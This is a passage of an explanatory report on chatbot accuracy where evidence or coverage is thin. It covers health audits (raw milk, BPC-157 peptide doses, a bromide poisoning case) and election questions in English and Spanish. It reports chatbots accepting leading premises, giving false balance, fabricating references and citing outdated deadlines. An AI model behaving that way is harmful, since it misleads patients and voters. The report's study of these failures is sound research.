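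Some of these corrections might have happened anyway, through chance variation between answers or because other outlets had debunked the same claims. But in several cases the model cited Full Fact's article, which is good evidence that the article prompted the correction. The articles did not always help. Two versions of Gemini continued to treat an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission, while a third version and Grok used the fact-check to correct their answers. Grok also withdrew a made-up quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly said that he was not the mayor of New York.

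Full Fact does not report how many questions the models answered correctly, so we cannot calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images themselves, so some models may have been guessing about pictures they could not see. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its current website consistently debunked the same claims. That retest took place after Full Fact contacted the company, when the fact-checks were already online, so it does not show how the website would have answered before they were published.

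Other evidence suggests that giving models good sources works better than having them reason more. In the experiment that Stanford Cyber Policy Center describes, reasoning raised chatbots' fact-checking scores by only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, far less than curated fact-checks did. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks can also greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data, NPR reports. A single article from a trusted source often seems to be enough, which is evidence against the idea that sheer volume determines what chatbots say. But fact-checkers have to notice a claim before they can write about it, and few will investigate a story about laboratories in Armenia.

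### How often people meet such answers

None of these tests involved ordinary users, so they cannot show whether anyone believed the false answers. Alyukov and colleagues think few people would see such an answer in normal use, because a person would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards would then have to fail.

That may be too reassuring. Few people would think to ask about 13 laboratories in Armenia, but someone who has just read the story on social media might well ask whether it is true. The same thing happened on Google when people searched for the wording of a false headline. These people are trying to check a rumour, and a chatbot that presents it as "conflicting reports" could leave them less sure that it is false.

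Outsiders can't count these conversations because, as Sadeghi points out, a chatbot's answer usually goes to one person in private, whereas researchers can see a false post on social media. AI companies could settle much of the argument by publishing how often their chatbots cite known propaganda sites and on which subjects. Alyukov and colleagues ask them to release aggregated data of this kind.

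## Fringe diets and unproven peptides

Fact-checkers can fill some information voids by publishing an article, but they cannot fill a gap in the evidence, because nobody knows the answer. Diets and supplements have many such gaps. On most of these topics, enthusiasts, sellers and clinics still publish meal plans, testimonials and dosing schedules, while doctors and regulators often write little beyond advice against use. A chatbot therefore has plenty of text to learn from and cite, much of it by people who already believe in the treatment.

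The main test of chatbots on such subjects is an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. Nicholas Tiller, who studies health misinformation at the Lundquist Institute in California, conducted it with six colleagues.

### An audit of 250 health answers

In February 2025, Tiller's team asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions, ten on each of five subjects. Two experts in each subject rated the answers. They counted an answer as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment or harm, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. They judged 124 of the 250 answers (49.6%) problematic, and 49 of those highly problematic.

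The percentages for vaccines and cancer come from epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026), and Tiller gave the one for nutrition in The Star's *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?* Subtracting the problematic answers on these three subjects from the total leaves 64 for the other two combined. The last column gives a standardised score from CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, on which higher is worse.

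| Subject | Problematic answers | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 11 of 50 (22%) | −2.57 |
| Cancer | 13 of 50 (26%) | −2.12 |
| Stem cells | 64 of 100, together with athletic performance | +1.25 |
| Athletic performance | (see above) | +3.74 |
| Nutrition | 36 of 50 (72%) | +4.35 |

The choice of chatbot mattered much less, and the overall differences between chatbots were not statistically significant. Grok gave problematic answers 58% of the time, ChatGPT 52% and Meta AI 50%, while Gemini and DeepSeek averaged 44%.

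Chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions, and both refusals came from Meta AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) describes them. When asked for the best anabolic steroids for building muscle, Meta AI replied that it could not give information on illegal drug use. When asked about alternatives to chemotherapy, it suggested seeing a medical professional. Tiller considered both responses reasonable, but Meta AI did not say in either that the evidence was missing. Tiller said it was "unbelievably infrequent" for a chatbot to admit that it did not know something or to challenge the question.

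References did not help readers judge how much research supported an answer. The researchers made 25 requests for ten scientific references each and never got a fully accurate list, and some of the papers did not exist.

### Thin evidence or leading questions?

The ranking seems to support the idea that chatbots do worse where evidence is thin. Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science at the University of Tübingen, suggests this explanation in an article republished by ScienceAlert. Vaccines and cancer have large, well-organised bodies of research, whereas nutrition and athletic performance have less rigorous evidence and a lot of conflicting advice online.

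However, the audit was not designed to cover questions that nobody can answer. BMJ Group describes its questions as "clear evidence based questions", and the closed ones often had a single correct answer that matched the scientific consensus. When a chatbot got one of those wrong, experts already knew the answer. Asker Jeukendrup, a sports nutrition researcher and co-author of the audit, writes in *When AI gets health questions wrong* that nutrition and performance are "already saturated with commercial claims". On this account, the problem is too much bad material, which may exist alongside good research.

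Thin evidence could also have raised the nutrition figure by affecting how answers were scored. Eickhoff gives "Which supplements are best for overall health?" as an example of a question people ask. If few supplements have been shown to work, almost any list of recommendations could lead someone to an ineffective product, so a strict rater would mark it down, while a list of recommended childhood vaccines would pass. The lower mark is fair, because a good answer would explain how weak the evidence is, but a chatbot could score badly without getting any fact wrong.

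The other possible cause is the wording of the questions. Tiller's team wrote them to push chatbots towards misinformation, including one about how much raw milk to drink for health benefits. Chatbots often accept such premises. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites an earlier study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which models initially complied with up to 100% of illogical medical requests.

Leading questions probably explain part of the high overall rate. They explain the ranking less well because the researchers used them for all five subjects, though some were more leading than others. A chatbot can answer "Does 5G cause cancer?" with a simple no. The raw milk question assumes a benefit and asks only for the amount, so a chatbot has to reject the premise to answer well. A few more questions of that kind in the nutrition set could have made a large difference.

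Based on the published totals, chatbots gave problematic answers to 59% of open-ended questions and 40% of closed ones. They gave highly problematic answers to 32% of open-ended questions and 7% of closed ones.

The 50 answers on each subject also came from only ten questions. If all five chatbots tend to fail on the same questions, the comparison is closer to two questions in ten answered badly for vaccines and seven in ten for nutrition, and the choice of questions could explain much of the difference. Different experts rated the answers on each subject, and the nutrition experts may have been stricter. A better test would ask about settled and unsettled matters within nutrition, word each question both neutrally and leadingly, and have the same people rate all the answers.

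For now, the most plausible reading is that the wording inflated the total, while weak evidence and heavy promotion together made nutrition the chatbots' worst subject. Weak evidence alone does not easily explain the nutrition result, because the chatbots did better on stem cells, even though many stem cell treatments on sale are unproven.

How realistic the audit's leading questions are depends on who is asking. Eickhoff thinks the error rates probably overstate what people would get with neutral wording. Tiller replies in HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* that people who believe in raw milk will already use "that kind of language" when they search. Both can be right, because a curious person might ask whether raw milk is safe, while someone who has spent a month on a raw milk forum might ask how much to drink. The second person needs a correction more,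 but their question is less likely to produce one.

### Newer tests of nutrition advice

Newer models have replaced all those in the audit, and Tiller told The Star that chatbots are likely giving more appropriate answers today. A later test supports this, although it covered much more mainstream diets. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets in May 2026. They drew the themes from Google Trends, health forums and vegetarian websites, and ten lay people checked that the wording sounded natural. Five raters with training in clinical nutrition then judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

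They classified 47 of the 290 answers (16%) as potentially harmful. DeepSeek gave 6 of these, ChatGPT 7, Copilot 8, Gemini 12 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao 14, but the differences between chatbots were not statistically significant. The fall from 72% to 16% must be partly due to better models and partly due to gentler questions, but the two studies cannot show how much each contributed.

All 47 potentially harmful answers came from 14 of the 58 questions, where they made up two-thirds of the answers. This is good evidence that chatbots fail on the same questions, so ten questions per subject was a small number for Tiller's audit.

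Some of the 14 questions had firm answers. Professional guidance is clear that vegans need vitamin B12 from supplements or fortified foods, yet some chatbots were ambiguous about which sources are reliable. Other questions concerned seaweed as a source of iodine and Brazil nuts as a source of selenium, but the amounts in both foods vary so much that a fixed serving may supply too little or too much. The questions also covered pregnancy, and Zhou and colleagues note that evidence on vegan pregnancy is limited. The chatbots therefore gave harmful answers both where guidance was good and where it was limited.

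Many of these answers were mostly correct but dangerous because of an ambiguous exception or a missing warning, such as to see a doctor about numbness after a change of diet. Readers would find these flaws harder to notice than an outright falsehood. But the researchers kept only questions that general evidence-based guidance could answer, so this test, like Tiller's, provides little evidence about true evidence gaps.

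Chatbots can also be wrong where any dietitian would know better, as with meal plans for teenagers. In a study from Turkey published in March 2026, five chatbots wrote three-day plans for fictional 15-year-olds who were overweight or obese. The Star reports that the plans had about 700 fewer calories a day than a dietitian's. Science News Explores' *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice* also reports that the plans often cut too much for growing adolescents.

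Human experts also make mistakes about diet. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* compared chatbots' and human experts' answers to patients' questions about weight-loss surgery. About 17% of the experts' answers were incorrect, compared with 5% of the chatbots', and neither of the two ChatGPT versions got any wrong. On lifestyle changes, 27% of the experts' answers were incorrect. The models were older ones, and surgeons may know more about surgery than about diet. Still, the diet advice a patient gets from a chatbot is not always worse than what an expert would have given.

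More than 500 readers told *The New York Times* about using chatbots for nutrition, and their stories, which The Star reprinted, were overwhelmingly positive. One was a 76-year-old vegan whose doctor had recommended chicken and steak for protein. The doctor had no vegan alternatives to offer and suggested ChatGPT, which produced menus with lentils, quinoa and chia seeds. People who write to a newspaper are not a fair sample, but most of these uses were sensible. The readers were planning meals or adding up sodium, and plenty of good information is available for both tasks.

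The bad experiences mostly involved restrictive diets. A dietitian in California described a patient with bloating and stomach pain who, after many conversations with ChatGPT, ate only papaya, spinach, chicken and eggs for months, lost a worrying amount of weight and began to lose hair. Another man followed a chatbot's advice to eat a high-fat, low-carbohydrate diet for several weeks before remembering that his doctor had told him to limit animal protein because of kidney stones. The chatbot had not asked about his medical history, and it advised him to stop the diet when he mentioned the doctor's instruction.

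### Raw milk, question by question

A single diet can raise both settled questions and questions that no one can answer. Raw milk is an example. European Union law defines it as milk that has not been heated above 40°C or treated to the same effect, according to *Risk‐Benefit Assessment of Foods*. Pasteurisation heats milk to kill bacteria.

Unpasteurised dairy is known to be riskier than pasteurised dairy. *Public health risks of raw milk consumption* cites a 2017 study that found unpasteurised dairy products cause 840 times more illnesses and 45 times more hospitalisations than pasteurised ones. It also reports 26 outbreaks in North America from 2000 to 2009, with an estimated 545 illnesses and 7 infant deaths.

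The nutritional question is nearly as clear. Pasteurisation can slightly reduce vitamins B1, B2 and C and folate, but according to *Disinformation From Within and Brandolini's Law*, raw milk contains only low levels of half of these vitamins. Pasteurised milk is just as digestible as raw milk. A chatbot should be able to answer both questions easily, because health agencies have published on them for decades.

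Whether raw milk prevents allergies is less certain. *Risk‐Benefit Assessment of Foods* lists allergy prevention among the benefits claimed in a continuing debate. *Public health risks of raw milk consumption* notes some links between raw milk and fewer allergies, but concludes that beliefs in raw milk's benefits are not evidence-based and that the risks outweigh the benefits. These links are weak evidence in any case, because children who drink raw milk often grow up on farms, and they differ from other children in many other ways.

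Producers and public health writers also disagree about whether careful farming makes raw milk safe enough. *Suppression of pathogens in properly refrigerated raw milk* cites monitoring programmes in six countries that rarely detected dangerous bacteria, and describes a Californian farm that tests every lot before bottling it. This is consistent with the 2017 study, because a risk hundreds of times higher than a very small one can still be low per glass. A healthy adult might want to know the risk per glass, which the outbreak counts don't give. Parents would reasonably accept much less risk for an infant.

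Tiller's audit asked five chatbots how much raw milk to drink for health benefits. The question has no answer, because nobody has established a benefit that would require a particular amount. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes the question but none of the chatbots' replies. Going by the audit's other results, chatbots should do best on a closed question about safety and worst on this one, which is open-ended and assumes a benefit.

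"Experts disagree" is a fair summary of the evidence on allergies, but it would be false balance if a model said it about the comparison of risk. Tiller's team marked down this kind of false balance, as when Grok made the scientific consensus on COVID-19 vaccines look like an open debate.

A model also cannot simply copy the position of people in authority. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became US health secretary in 2025, has proposed removing restrictions on buying raw milk, and *Disinformation From Within and Brandolini's Law* criticises the physician Vinay Prasad for agreeing. Prasad cited the cooking magazine *Bon Appétit* for one claim about nutrition. The officials' views changed the politics of raw milk but added no evidence about bacteria.

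### BPC-157 and the missing dose

The gap is much larger for BPC-157, a peptide (short chain) of 15 amino acids that people inject in the hope of healing injured joints, tendons and muscles. No one has approved it as a medicine, but it is widely available on the black market, according to *Multifunctionality and Possible Medical Application of the BPC 157 Peptide*.

Scientists have published many papers about BPC-157. A 2025 review by Vasireddi and colleagues found 36 eligible studies, but 35 of them were in animals or cells. *BPC-157 as an Investigational Peptide Therapeutic* reports consistent benefits in injured rodents and almost no high-quality data from people. A single research group at the University of Zagreb did most of the original experiments, and few other laboratories have repeated them.

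The human studies are tiny. In one, doctors reviewed the records of 12 patients who had received injections for knee pain and found that 11 had felt better. *From Regeneration to Analgesia* notes that follow-up varied between patients and that some also received a second peptide. The study had no comparison group, so the improvement could have come from the injections, the passage of time or the patients' expectations. The doctors also had no proper scale for measuring how much patients had improved.

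Researchers usually start to establish a drug's dose with a trial in healthy volunteers, measuring how long the drug stays in the body and what side effects appear. One such trial of BPC-157 began in 2015 with 42 volunteers, but the researchers cancelled the submission of its results in 2016. No human dose has therefore been established, and any dose people quote comes from animal experiments, sellers or users' experiments on themselves.

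Unlike a question about an obscure birthday, which has a right answer, a question about BPC-157 dosing has no answer known to be safe and effective. A suggested dose would have no evidence behind it even if it matched every page on the web.

Ordinary precautions also work less well here. In The Star, the dietitian Dawn Clifford suggests putting the same question to several chatbots, since different answers suggest that at least one is wrong. But several chatbots may give the same dose because they were trained on the same pages. Clifford also suggests checking that references come from reliable places such as peer-reviewed journals. That would correct most of the claims raw milk enthusiasts make, but the journals contain many favourable animal studies of BPC-157, which a reader could easily mistake for proof that the drug works in people.

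Very little is documented about people who ask chatbots for peptide doses. Surveys show only high interest in related subjects. Zhou and colleagues cite one in which 59% of people who had recently used AI for health had asked about nutrition or exercise, and The Star mentions another in which a third of 1,000 American adults had used AI to make a nutrition or weight-loss plan. Neither figure covers injections. The nearest test is the steroid question in Tiller's audit, which Meta AI refused. There was only one other refusal, so the other four chatbots must have given some kind of answer, though perhaps a cautionary one.

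It is therefore unknown whether chatbots give out doses more readily than forums do, or whether anyone has been harmed by taking a dose a chatbot gave them. A chatbot could be useful if it told people that the evidence comes almost entirely from rodents, which a seller has little reason to mention. Researchers could test this fairly easily by asking current models about a dozen popular peptides and checking whether each answer discloses the lack of human trials.

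### A man poisoned by a salt substitute

The best-known injury connected with a chatbot's diet advice did not involve a gap in the evidence. In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and replaced salt with it for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent about three weeks in hospital. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

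The doctors could not find out what ChatGPT had told him, because they did not have the conversation. From the timing, they thought he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that the context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. The man's conversation may have gone differently. He may have seen a warning and ignored it, or applied an answer about cleaning products to food.

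Good guidance on bromide existed, and any pharmacist could have warned this man. *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide*, a European food safety review from January 2025, summarises case reports of drowsiness, rashes and loss of appetite in adults with high intakes. Infants given bromide for seizures suffered ill effects at blood levels of 890 to 1,230 mg per litre, lower than the man's.

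A lack of knowledge about bromide therefore cannot explain the answer. The ambiguity of the question is a more likely explanation. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, so an answer that is correct for chemistry could poison someone who applies it to food. Doctors once recommended the swap in food, too. *Bromide of Sodium*, a medical note from 1871, describes sodium bromide as tasting very like common salt and suggests mixing it into bread, butter, eggs or milk to treat epilepsy. Nothing connects that note with ChatGPT's answer, but it shows how easily "can replace" can mislead when someone repeats it without saying what the replacement is for.

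Information voids may make poor answers more common, but chatbots also give poor answers where expert guidance is available. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) describes a study of four major chatbots whose unsafe answers included recommending that infants drink water, though parents can easily find good guidance on this. In Tiller's audit, about a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic.

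The bromide case may still have involved a narrower void. Pages about cutting down on salt rarely warn against sodium bromide, since almost nobody would think of eating it. The warnings are in texts on toxicology and the history of medicine, which someone looking for a salt substitute has no reason to open. This gap resembles the problematic queries that Golebiewski and boyd describe. A web search for salt substitutes might also have missed the warning, but it would probably have led to products meant for eating.

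## Local voting rules and questions in other languages

Unlike questions about peptides, questions about voting rules nearly always have an answer that somebody knows. A legislature or court sets the rule, and an election office publishes it. But the answer may be on a county website that is only in English, and it may have changed since the last election. An English-only page creates an access gap for a voter who reads only Spanish. A recent change can also create a temporary coverage gap, because many pages still describe the old rule and few describe the new one.

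A chatbot can get local voting rules wrong for three reasons. There may be few pages in the voter's language, the pages it finds may be out of date, or it may not search or may miss the official page. Election offices can help with the first two by publishing more pages in voters' languages and updating or removing old ones, but the third is up to the chatbot's developer.

### Six chatbots in ten states

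In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked six chatbots 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, with web search available, and collected 2,400 responses. Three-quarters of the questions were ordinary, such as when to post a ballot, and the rest were leading questions about fraud and other controversies. The table shows the share of ordinary questions that each chatbot answered accurately and completely, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Claude are calculated from the drops between English and Spanish that the paper reports.

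| Chatbot | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | under 64% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |
| All six | 71% | 55% |

Most of the weaker answers got the main point right but left something out. Only 12% of English answers and 18% of Spanish ones contained outdated or false information. De la Fuente and colleagues describe the 12% as the answers that could seriously mislead a voter. But their coding rules define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline, so the share of risky English answers may be closer to 29%, which includes the incomplete answers.

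This was a hard test because the researchers chose the states partly for their recent rule changes and lawsuits. They also asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces instead of the apps that voters use.

Chatbots have made fewer errors on more routine questions. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's AI answers contained factual errors in autumn 2025, but none did in early 2026. Google's result is weaker evidence of improvement because, partway through the second round, Google began replacing its election summaries with bare lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. These lists made up at least 79 of the 402 responses. ChatGPT's improvement looks real, but only 39% of its answers mentioned the state's election website, and 89% of its lists of candidates for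 governor were incomplete.

### Old rules that chatbots still repeat

Arizona voters get a few days after an election to fix a mail ballot whose signature could not be verified. The state temporarily shortened this period from five business days to five calendar days, which moved the 2026 deadline from Tuesday 10 November to Sunday 8 November. Every chatbot except Gemini gave the old rule in at least one language, so a voter who followed that rule could have been two days late.

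Old pages are the natural explanation, though Gemini's success suggests that the new rule could be found. The evidence is stronger in Pennsylvania, where all six chatbots made the same mistake in at least one language. They told voters that a mail ballot could be rejected solely because the date on its envelope was wrong or missing, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. In Minnesota, chatbots often said that an absentee ballot witness must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. The state had opened the role to any adult US citizen in 2024, which left two years for newer pages to appear.

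Some of the old pages are probably official. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election offices to look for outdated PDFs and material from past elections still online. A chatbot that always prioritized government websites could still find the wrong deadline on one of them.

Other errors came from the models. DeepSeek gave 2024 election dates 15 times and described the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 responses. A model that gets the current year wrong can misinterpret even an up-to-date page.

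Chatbots did better when the question named the exact rule. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When asked directly about this rule, the chatbots mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 responses. In 36 responses to broader questions about voting by mail, they mentioned the number nine times and the signature check four times. Voters who have never heard of a rule can't ask about it, much as Belkin's work on information seeking would predict.

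### The same web, different error rates

A study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) found large differences in how many mistakes chatbots make. Since they all depend on the same web, this suggests that missing and outdated pages are not the main cause. The researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven AI tools in 63 closely fought races. They had collected 151,872 answers by late October, according to Gardner (2026) in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

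In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers were outdated or inaccurate, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each tool answered the same number of questions, the other four (Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode) must have averaged about 7%. Gardner concludes that the platform matters more than the question.

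A voter could have asked the same question on the same day and got a much better answer elsewhere, so the information must have been available for many questions. This is evidence against the void being the only cause of poor answers, but it probably contributes. Nearly any chatbot can give the date of a presidential election, while a weak one is more likely to get an obscure local deadline wrong. The study did not compare well-covered rules with poorly covered ones, so it cannot show how much of the 13.9% comes from the void.

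The ISD results suggest that the balance varies by state. In Ohio, the best chatbot answered 83% of questions accurately and completely and the worst 30%. In North Carolina, the range was 87% to 27%. In Arizona, no chatbot exceeded 70%, and the worst was only 23 points behind the best. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that Arizona lacks easily found, up-to-date information, while the chatbots' abilities explain most of the variation in the other two states. The inference is reasonable, but each percentage is based on 30 answers. The signature deadline accounts for only two of those answers, so other factors must also have kept Arizona's top score low.

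Ordinary web searches also miss some official answers, such as a voter's polling place or district, because finding them usually requires typing an address into a lookup tool. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test of 3,000 AI-written voter guides, in which chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time. When they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time. The false information in the guides usually came from other AI-generated websites. ChatGPT handled polling places better in States United's test, referring voters to a state election website in 88% of its answers.

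The companies disputed parts of the findings when NPR covered the IFPG study in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of their work through a developer interface. IFPG said it had compared Claude's answers through that interface with those on the web and found them similar. Even with Claude excluded, Copilot's error rate would be more than three times the average of the best four tools. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

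OpenAI's reply seems to concern a separate test, in which NPR pressed five chatbots to suggest candidates. The company said the experiment did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Meta, whose chatbot was included only in NPR's test, cited its spending on safety and security. SpaceX, which makes Grok, did not respond.

These studies measured answers, so they can't show how many voters acted on a wrong one. The number who saw one may be fairly small. Wilkins cites a Pew survey from late October in which 8% of voters had used a chatbot to look up election information. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% planned to ask chatbots for political information, with young voters and voters of colour the most likely to do so. These figures leave out people who only read the AI summary above their search results.

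### Why answers are worse in Spanish

The gap between languages dates back to at least 2024, when Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reported that five models answered 25 questions less accurately in Spanish than in English. When asked about voter fraud in English, Gemini correctly said it was very rare, but in Spanish it listed methods for rooting fraud out.

The most obvious explanation is a shortage of Spanish pages, which de la Fuente has named as a possible cause, according to ISD (2026). Spanish pages about a county's rules are probably also rare in training data, and models recall rare facts badly. But chatbots that search the web can read English pages and answer in Spanish, and they already do this routinely. Gardner reports that only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish.

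Other evidence suggests that the shortage is not the main cause. GPT-5.5 lost only 7 points in Spanish while DeepSeek and Muse Spark lost 23, though all three faced the same shortage. Answers about states with more Spanish speakers, whose election offices have more reason to publish in Spanish, were not clearly more complete. The chatbots also cited a similar mix of government and other sources in both languages.

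Failure to search probably explains more of the 16-point gap. In the ISD study, when answers to ordinary questions cited no sources, only about a third were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. De la Fuente and colleagues think the model had probably not searched before giving these answers. On the leading questions, about 3% of English answers had no sources, compared with one in six Spanish answers. They do not give this comparison for ordinary questions, so it is hard to say how much of the gap failure to search explains.

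A chatbot's accuracy seems to depend more on whether it searches than on whether it cites mostly official pages. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate chatbots in English, but government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's. Civic nonprofits often publish the same rules, and a good summary may be easier for a model to use than a statute.

The chatbots also left out more information in Spanish. Almost two-thirds of the decline came from answers that were incomplete or ambiguous rather than false. For "Can I vote by mail?", the share of complete and accurate answers fell from 77% in English to 42% in Spanish, even though Spanish answers overall were at least as long as English ones. Literal translation also caused confusion, for example by blurring the difference between a polling place and a county election office.

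The gap between English and Spanish almost disappeared on the leading questions, where the chatbots rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. Journalists had covered many of these claims thoroughly, and rejecting a claim takes less detail than explaining how to vote. The models' Spanish therefore seems good enough, and the difficulty is in including every deadline and exception from an English source when answering in Spanish.

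IFPG also found that in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of Spanish answers about voting were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A refusal that sends the voter to an election office is better than a wrong deadline, but these figures combine refusals with technical failures.

Researchers could separate these causes by asking each question in Spanish with no search, with a search limited to Spanish pages, and with the official English page supplied. If the answers were still incomplete with the official page supplied, neither a shortage of Spanish pages nor a failed search could explain it.

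### Chinese questions that have an answer

Speakers of other languages may get poor answers even when plenty of material is available. In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) put 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese search logs to three search engines, three language models without web search, and three AI summary tools. More than half of the questions were about health. For the search engines, they counted the first result that gave a clear yes or no as the answer.

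When the systems gave a definite answer, they were right 73% to 79% of the time, and no type of system was clearly best. That is not much better than always answering "yes", which would be right for 69% of the questions.

The systems differed more in how often they gave a definite answer than in how often those answers were right. Out of 100 questions, Baidu's search results gave 72 right answers and 24 wrong ones, while its AI summaries gave 58 right and 21 wrong. The language model Qwen-Max gave only 34 right answers but just 9 wrong ones, because it gave no definite answer to the rest. Some answers marked wrong may be right today, since the answer key relies on passages from a dataset published in 2023 and the researchers collected the web results in early 2026.

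The study provides little evidence about thin coverage outside English. The Chinese-language web is enormous, the researchers did not ask the same questions in English, and they kept only questions that a passage in the dataset answered. More than half of the original queries had no such passage, and any information voids would be among those queries.

The study also found that all nine systems did worse when the correct answer was "no", a weakness that could matter in any language. The search engines' accuracy fell from over 88% on "yes" questions to between 32% and 45% on "no" questions, and reading three clear results instead of one barely helped. Liu and colleagues suggest that web pages are more likely to say that something is true than that it is false, and that language models tend to accept the user's premise. The ISD researchers saw a similar error in the American answers. Chatbots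 repeatedly suggested that anyone could return another voter's ballot, which is a crime in some states.

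## How a model should answer when evidence is thin

Someone who asks a chatbot about an untested diet has no official page to check, whereas a voter who is given the wrong deadline could usually have found the right one on such a page. The chatbot still has to reply, and the best reply depends on why good guidance is missing and on what the person will do after reading it.

### One question, five replies

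Suppose a person who takes levothyroxine, the usual tablet for an underactive thyroid, starts eating only meat and asks a chatbot whether the diet changes how the tablet works. No study has tested this, but doctors know that the gut absorbs levothyroxine best on an empty stomach, and that coffee, soya, fibre, calcium tablets and iron tablets can reduce how much reaches the blood. A routine blood test measures thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which the pituitary gland releases in larger amounts when the body has too little thyroid hormone.

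Suppose also that a web search finds four pages on the question, all by people who promote the diet. The chatbot could reply in any of these ways.

| Reply | What the chatbot might write |
|---|---|
| Decline | It cannot advise on this, and the person should see a doctor. |
| State uncertainty | It is not sure, but the diet probably makes little difference. |
| Describe the sources | It found no study. Four pages claim that the diet lets people cut their dose, but promoters of the diet wrote all four, and three of them repeat one man's story from the fourth. |
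| Reason from nearby facts | Nobody has tested the diet. Going by what is known about absorption, giving up fibre and soya could increase the amount absorbed, while drinking more coffee with the tablet could reduce it. |
| Refer | A doctor can order a TSH test about six weeks after the change of diet. Until then, the person should stay on the present dose. |

Declining to answer keeps the chatbot from repeating the claim about cutting the dose. But a person who then searches the web will find the four pages that make the claim, with nobody to point out that they all repeat one story.

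The reply that only states uncertainty is short and honest, but it doesn't explain the doubt. "I'm not sure" could mean that the model never learned the answer, that experts disagree, or that nobody has studied the question. Here nobody has studied it, and the person needs to know that, because asking a second chatbot or reading for another hour won't help.

Describing the sources gives the person something to check. It is also easier for the model to count the pages it has than to estimate its own accuracy. But describing poor sources doesn't help the person decide what to do.

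A model can use what it has learned to reason from related facts, but its conclusions can sound sensible and still be wrong. For example, it might conclude that meat interferes with levothyroxine because iron tablets do and meat contains iron. But a standard iron tablet contains about 65 mg of iron, roughly as much as 2.5 kg of beef, and much of the iron in meat is in a different chemical form, so the effect of tablets is weak evidence about the effect of steak. Other facts suggest different conclusions. Doctors set a full dose of levothyroxine partly by body weight, so someone who loses a lot of weight on the diet may need less of it, regardless of how the diet affects absorption.

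Referring the person to a doctor is the most useful reply because the doctor can order a TSH blood test. A study of the diet would show what happens to the average person, but the test shows whether this person's dose is right, whichever way the diet affects it. Once the person knows that, the missing study matters much less. The reply has to name the test because a busy doctor may not have heard of the diet's effect on the tablet either, so "see a doctor" alone would be less useful.

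These replies work better together. In about six sentences, a good answer could open by saying that nobody has studied the question, give the two or three relevant facts as an inference, describe the four pages in a sentence, and end with the test and a warning not to change the dose alone. The order matters. Meta AI's warning about a false story, for example, came only in the sixth paragraph.

### What readers do with "I'm not sure, but"

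Chatbots can easily express doubt in an answer, so researchers have studied hedged wording more than the other replies. In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 Americans answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024). Three groups saw answers from a made-up AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and half were correct. One group saw the answers unchanged. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was personal for one group ("I'm not sure, but") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but"). A fourth group had no AI, and everyone could use the web.

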